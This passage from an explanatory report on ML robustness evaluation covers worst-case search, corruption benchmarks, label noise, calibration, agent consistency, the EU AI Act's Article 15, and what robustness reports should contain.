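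TESTNAV had to test between 35.8% and 89.3% of the conditions to find the whole front. Testing in random order would take 92% to 97% on average for fronts of this size. TESTNAV was up to 2.15 times as fast as other searches that also found the whole front. But by a measure of how early a search finds the front, it came first in only three of eight comparisons. A simple search that repeatedly moves to the best neighbouring condition came first in another three, and an ordinary genetic algorithm in the other two. Arif and colleagues had tuned TESTNAV's settings on these datasets, which probably makes it look better than it is. Pareto search seems worthwhile for the photographs, while for text and code the simpler methods are often as good or better.

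The savings are modest for a space that researchers could test in full, and they may be larger in bigger spaces. But someone searching a bigger space wouldn't know when to stop. Arif and colleagues know that the search had found everything after 35.8% of the conditions only because they had already tested all of them. In one comparison on the photographs, TESTNAV finished with 99.3% of the front, so even a large number of tests doesn't guarantee a complete result.

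### What a search proves

If a search finds a condition in which a model is 40% accurate, and a fresh measurement confirms it, the worst-case accuracy over the search space is at most 40%. In symbols, $\min_{c\in\Omega} a_c \le a_{c'}$ for any condition $c'$ in the space $\Omega$, however it was found. A search therefore gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, but it doesn't prove that no worse condition exists, and a longer or better search can only lower the bound.

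If a model passes in all of 81 randomly drawn conditions, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 3.7% of all possible conditions. But the 16 worst sets of variables in SAVAGE's full count make up only 0.3% of the total, so a model could easily pass all 81 draws and still fail severely in a condition that wasn't drawn.

To show that nothing worse exists, researchers have to test everything or make an assumption. Testing all 1,296 conditions establishes the minimum for those test examples and those six levels, but not for levels in between or for other kinds of damage. On Cora, the natural assumption is that more damage never improves accuracy. This fits the data, since the few rises in accuracy are within the noise. If it holds, the most damaged condition is the worst within the grid's ranges, including between its levels. But the assumption concerns only how much is missing.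 If the same share of features disappeared mainly from papers in one subject area, accuracy could be lower than in any condition in the grid.

The strength of the search also affects comparisons between models. In the table of cleaning methods, BoostClean looks slightly more robust than the rest under the random search, at 0.81, with KNN and two of the simple methods at 0.80. Under the beam search, KNN is far ahead, at 0.67 against 0.46 for BoostClean. A model can appear robust because the search was too weak or because its failures are unusually hard to find. Researchers comparing models by their measured worst case should give each one the same search budget, then test every model on the conditions found for the others.

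## What do these scores establish about reliability in use?

When Wang and colleagues removed 90% of Cora's features at random and trained a GCN on the rest, it classified 84.29% of the test papers correctly. This supports only the claim that a model of this design, trained with these settings on this graph, keeps about this accuracy under this kind of damage. Most users want to know something broader, such as whether a fraud detector will still work next year when some of its records have gaps. To answer that from a robustness score, they have to assume that the simulated defects are a good guide to the real ones and that accuracy reflects the errors they care about, and either assumption can be wrong.

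### Defects outside the test

A model that copes well with every defect in a test can still cope badly with one the test leaves out. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* gave an early example in 2021. It compared a standard ResNet-50 with four models that other researchers had shown to be more robust on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption. It then tested all five on two new corruptions. "Border" paints over the edges of an image, and "obstruction" paints over a square somewhere inside it.

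The scores below are error rates relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better. The ImageNet-C column combines the paper's averages for two groups of corruptions.

| Model | ImageNet-C | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 77 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 70 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 64 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 61 | 60 | 72 |

Three of the four robust models did worse than the standard one on both new corruptions. DeepAugment, which did best on ImageNet-C, did worst on both of the new corruptions.

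The researchers chose these two corruptions with a measure of how much robustness carries over from one corruption to another. They train one copy of a model on images with corruption 1, another on images with corruption 2, and a third on clean images only. If $R_c^{(m)}$ is the retention ratio under corruption $c$ of the copy trained on corruption $m$, with $m=0$ for the clean copy, the overlap is

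$$O_{1,2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_2^{(1)}-R_2^{(0)}}{R_2^{(2)}-R_2^{(0)}}+\frac{R_1^{(2)}-R_1^{(0)}}{R_1^{(1)}-R_1^{(0)}}\right)\right\}.$$

The overlap between two corruptions is 1 if training on either helps as much as training on the other, and 0 if training on neither helps with the other. Border and obstruction had an overlap of 0 with all 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. They are therefore unusually hard cases, picked from a larger group of candidates, so robustness may carry over better to a typical new corruption.

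Because of overlap, a plain mean over ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions also mostly measures robustness to noise and blur. Three of the corruptions are kinds of noise and four are kinds of blur, and they overlap heavily. ANT's score improved by 21 points on a group made up of these and pixelation, but by only 5 points on the other seven corruptions.

### Simulated and natural change

A simulated defect may not resemble the real one, even if they share a name. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, checked this for models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They trained the models on ordinary street photographs, then tested them on the same kind of photograph with the 15 simulated corruptions and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. For each class, they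 divided the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area the two regions cover, then averaged the results over the classes.

| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation between models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A model's mean score over the 15 simulated corruptions is a fairly good guide to how well it does in real bad weather, and its lowest score is a slightly better one. But the score on simulated fog is a poor guide to performance in real fog, and the score on simulated frost is a better one. The brightness score is only weakly related to performance at night, which is less surprising because that corruption makes images brighter, not darker.

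The correlation of 0.759 between models' scores in simulated and real weather does not justify Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that researchers no longer need to collect photographs in the wild. It leaves about 42% of the variation between models unexplained, and it describes only their relative performance. If every model scored 20 points lower in real weather than in simulated weather, the correlation would be perfect, but the simulated scores would still be badly misleading. A city that wants to know whether a model is safe in fog therefore still has to test it in real fog.

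Models can also rank differently from one test to another. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares image classifiers trained from scratch, by fine-tuning, and by distillation, in which one model learns from another. It found that their ranking under natural changes did not hold on ImageNet-C, where the distilled models came last. The paper treats this result as tentative because its ImageNet-C test included only one fine-tuned model and one trained from scratch.

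### Random errors and biased errors

Simulated damage can also fall in unrealistic places. In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) tested 22 binary classifiers on 15 tables of data about subjects such as health, credit and unemployment. They flipped some of the training labels from one class to the other.

Randomly flipping labels did little harm. Robust-GBDT, a decision-tree method, had an accuracy of 85.35% with the original labels and 84.26% with 30 to 40% of them flipped. The researchers then flipped 30% of the labels in a single group, mostly in one direction, for example from "hypertension" to "no hypertension" among poor patients. This changed only about 7% of all labels, but it lowered the AUROC of ResNet, a neural network, by 4.4% on average. Random flips of 10 to 20% of all labels had lowered it by about 1%.

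A short calculation explains much of the difference. Take people with identical records, a share $p$ of whom are truly positive. The best prediction for all of them is "positive" if $p$ is above one half. If each label flips at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the share of positive labels becomes

$$p(1-\varepsilon)+(1-p)\varepsilon=\tfrac12+(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

Suppose a case has probability $p$ of being positive, and its label is flipped at random with probability $\varepsilon$. The recorded label is then positive with probability $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$. For any $\varepsilon$ below one half, this is above one half exactly when $p$ is, so a model with enough data can still learn the right prediction. Suppose instead that clerks record 30% of one group's positive cases as negative. The recorded label is then positive with probability $0.7p$, which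 is above one half only if $p$ is above about 71%. The model will learn the wrong prediction for everyone in the group whose $p$ lies between 50% and about 71%, and more data of the same kind won't correct it.

The type of error also affected which model did best. Boosted-tree methods were more consistent under random flips. Under biased flips, a neural network called FT Transformer had a higher peak AUROC than XGBoost on 10 of 13 datasets, and its average loss was a third smaller. However, its results varied more with its settings.

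Jackson and colleagues also tested what they call correlated noise, which flips labels only for people who meet two conditions at once, such as being both elderly and poor. On their unemployment data, this affected 4.39% of people and lowered the accuracy of CatBoost, another tree-based method, by only 0.12%. Yet some gaps between groups, such as the difference in how many true positives the models found, grew by up to 700%. Some of these gaps started close to zero, so a small change could produce a large percentage increase. But the problem could hardly have shown up in accuracy, which would fall by at most 4.39 points even if a model got every affected person wrong. The classes are also so unbalanced that always guessing the more common one would be right about 96.5% of the time.

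### Fewer missed cases, more false alarms

Worst-group accuracy would catch some of these failures, but a model can improve it at the expense of something else. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a hospital can run its model at either of two settings:

| | Cautious | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 60 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 40 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
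| Overall accuracy | 92% | 85% |
| Worst-class accuracy | 60% | 85% |
| Precision (share of flagged patients who are ill) | 60% | 39% |

The sensitive setting raises worst-class accuracy by 25 points, but most of the patients it flags are healthy. If a share $\pi$ of patients are ill, the model finds a share $r$ of them, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the healthy, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

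When a disease is rare, healthy patients greatly outnumber ill ones, so even a small rise in $f$ can lower precision a lot.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in *Change is Hard*, which compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets. Models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. On one collection of chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy was 41.7% with ordinary training and 74.7% with a method called GroupDRO. The methods in that comparison had no information about patient groups, so GroupDRO instead evened out performance between the two classes, much like the sensitive setting above.

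The paper calls the trade-off "fundamental", which is too strong. A better model could find 85 of the ill patients with only 40 false alarms, for a precision of 68%, higher than at either setting. But the result does mean that a gain in worst-group accuracy isn't enough to show that a model has improved. A hospital should also ask how many false alarms its doctors will have to check.

### Confident errors

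An error does less harm if the model signals that it is unsure, because the user can then ignore the prediction or check it. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. To measure this, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compute the *expected calibration error*,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar y_b-\bar c_b\big|,$$

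where $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions fall in bin $b$, $\bar y_b$ is their accuracy and $\bar c_b$ is their average confidence.

In the worst condition on Cora, the GCN is right 27.41% of the time. If it reported about 27% confidence for every paper, its calibration error would be close to zero, and a user who acts only on confident predictions would come to little harm. If it still reported 88% confidence at the same accuracy, its calibration error would be 0.61, and the user would act on answers that are mostly wrong.

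A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone find the errors. For that, the model needs *discrimination*, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

Calibration and discrimination can improve at different rates. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a database. After each task, the agent rated its confidence. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on customer-service tasks, but not on a set of general research tasks, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

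Mistakes in the test can distort these measures. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 customer-service tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, calibration scores rose, because an agent that confidently solves a task is scored as overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

### Success on average and success every time

Mean accuracy also doesn't measure whether a system fails on the same tasks each time. Suppose agent A always succeeds on 90% of its tasks and always fails on the rest, while agent B has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Both have a mean accuracy of 90%. If each agent tries every task five times, A succeeds in all five attempts on 90% of tasks, but B does so on only $0.9^5$, or about 59%.

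In general, let $p_t$ be the chance of success on task $t$ and $\bar p$ its average over $T$ tasks. If attempts at the same task are independent, the expected share of tasks on which an agent succeeds $k$ times out of $k$ satisfies

$$\bar p^{\,k}\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^{\,k}\;\le\;\bar p.$$

An agent that averages 90% can therefore have anywhere from a 35% to a 90% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Which agent is better depends on the user. A's failures are easier to learn and avoid, but B is better if someone can check the result and try again.

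Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and measured *outcome consistency*,

$$C=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2,$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. An agent that always gets the same result on a given task scores 1, even if the result is failure. With unlimited runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0. With five runs, it scores 0.2 on average by luck alone, so low scores look slightly better than they should.

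Consistency was low for all 15 models, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the models allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much faster. Most agents were robust to simulated tool failures, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

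Whether 90% is good enough depends on whether someone checks the work and how much harm the errors do. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can get a lot of use from an assistant that is right nine times out of ten, but a company that lets an equally accurate agent issue refunds without review will pay for its mistakes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so an error rate is a poor measure of expected harm. For the same reason, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their combined score.

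Safety-critical industries set much stricter limits than a typical accuracy test can check. For rarely used safety systems, the strictest level of one industrial standard requires the chance of dangerous failure to be below 1 in 10,000 each time the system is needed. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. The GCN's score in each heavily damaged condition on Cora appears to be based on only 270 predictions.

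### Scores and guarantees

A proof can sometimes establish what testing can't, because it covers every case within its assumptions. For example, a simple classifier might add up one contribution per feature, count a missing feature as zero, and answer "yes" if the total is above zero. For one applicant, whose correct answer is "yes", the five contributions are 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.8, which add up to 4.2.

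Removing the features with the largest positive contributions first does the most harm. Losing the largest leaves 2.2, losing the top two leaves 0.7, and losing the top three leaves −0.3. So the answer is guaranteed to stay "yes" if any two features are missing. There is no such guarantee with three missing, though only one of the ten possible combinations changes the answer. A test that removed three features at random would give a score of 90% for this applicant, and a few trials could easily miss the failure.

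Such a proof is harder for a neural network, whose features don't contribute separately. It is also harder if severity varies continuously, because nobody can test every value. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has this second difficulty. It measures how far an image model's output moves when a picture is compressed, blurred or brightened, using the radius of the smallest ball that contains the outputs for all versions of the picture. For a continuous setting, this radius can only be estimated from a sample. In a test with JPEG compression, the average estimate nearly stopped growing after five evenly spaced settings or 20 random ones. This is good evidence that the estimate is close, but a narrow range of settings between two samples could still produce a larger change.

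Test results can extend to the severities between tests if we assume a limit on how fast the model's margin changes. The *margin* is the score of the correct class minus the score of its nearest rival. If the margin can change by at most $L$ per unit of severity, and tests at intervals of $h$ all find a margin above $Lh/2$, then the model is right at every severity in between. It is difficult to prove a value of $L$ small enough to be useful.

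Even a valid proof of robustness covers only the damage it describes, and usually only the examples it has been applied to. The share of future examples it would cover still has to be estimated from a sample. On Cora, the damage comes before training, so a guarantee would have to cover the training process as well as the finished model.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must state the accuracy levels and relevant metrics in the instructions for use, and the system should be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

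Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and does not specify whether to measure average or worst-case accuracy. Under it, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*). Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* gives its own reading of the law, suggesting that providers document error rates and limits and keep reports of tests under difficult or imperfect conditions.

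These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed them in July 2026. Leaseurope, a trade association, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, one purpose of the delay was to make sure that the necessary standards are in place first.

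The Act's introduction, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, urges providers to describe performance clearly and without misleading statements. A provider would find it hard to defend declaring the GCN's "Worst Acc" of 75.59% without explaining that it is an average over single deficiencies.

### What a report should contain

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The tests used 22 kinds of disturbance, such as blurred images, irrelevant instructions and delayed commands, each at three levels of severity. Every disturbed trial had an undisturbed counterpart with the same task and random seed.

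They recommend reporting the clean and disturbed success rates under the same protocol first, then the retention ratio with its clean denominator, then results by type of disturbance, and finally results by severity. Results from four of their models show why all of these are useful. The last column gives the share of its clean success rate that each model kept in one of its worst conditions.

| Model | Clean | Disturbed | Retention ratio | One of its worst conditions |
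|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.00% | 62.68% | 64.62% | Strongest motion blur: 0.5% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.50% | 59.50% | 62.30% | No readings of the arm's position: 0.5% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.00% | 49.67% | 52.29% | Mildest irrelevant instruction: 1.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.50% | 48.64% | 52.58% | Mildest irrelevant instruction: 0.5% |

π0.5 has the best average of all seven models, yet it almost always fails under strong motion blur. Results by severity reveal another difference. π0.5 keeps 67.0% of its clean success under mild blur and 35.6% under medium blur, so it has some tolerance. AVA-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT fail as soon as a single irrelevant instruction appears. Severity can also change which model is best, as *CNS-Bench* (2025) found for image classifiers at seven levels of contrast.

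UniVLA, another of the seven, shows why the denominator, the clean success rate, matters. It keeps 50.23% of its clean success, about two points less than AVA-VLA. But its clean success rate is 79%, so it succeeds in 39.68% of disturbed trials, ten points less than AVA-VLA.

A report should also give the weights behind any average. Chen and colleagues count all 22 disturbances equally, and ten of them affect the camera image, so vision makes up 45% of the score. The seven models' average retention ratio is 57.8% with these weights and 60.1% if vision, language, position readings, commands and surroundings count equally. Neither weighting is wrong, but neither is likely to match conditions in a particular factory. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) similarly describes image robustness as expected accuracy over a set of corruptions, and notes that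 nobody knows how often each one occurs in the real world.

*LIBERO-MOR* tests one disturbance at a time, so its scores don't show how models perform under several at once. It also leaves uncertainty estimates for individual trials to future work, and small differences are hard to interpret without them. For example, AVA-VLA's one-point lead over a model called CogACT in undisturbed trials amounts to two successes out of 200.

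With those additions, a report on the GCN might contain the following:

| What to report | The GCN on Cora |
|---|---|
| Model and protocol | Three-layer GCN, retrained on the damaged graph for every condition |
| Clean accuracy and results by type and severity | 87.98% clean; 82.77% with half the same-area links missing, 70.28% with 90% missing; the same for features, papers and labels |
| Ratios with denominators | 70.28 / 87.98 = 80% with 90% of the same-area links missing |
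| All compound conditions, or at least the worst | 27.41%, 29.63%, 30.37% and 30.74%, with the damage in each |
| Accuracy of constant guessing | About 30% |
| Uncertainty | 22.4% to 33.0% for the worst condition, if its 270 predictions are independent |
| Averages with their weights | 58.72% if all 81 conditions count equally; 84.5% if each deficiency independently affects one dataset in ten |
| What the test leaves out | Wrong feature values, gaps that follow a pattern, calibration, and other graphs |

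All 81 accuracies fit in a nine-by-nine table, so there is little reason to leave them out. For larger grids, researchers can publish a file with every prediction and its confidence. Users could then apply their own weights, check the groups they care about, and see whether the model fails on the same examples each time.
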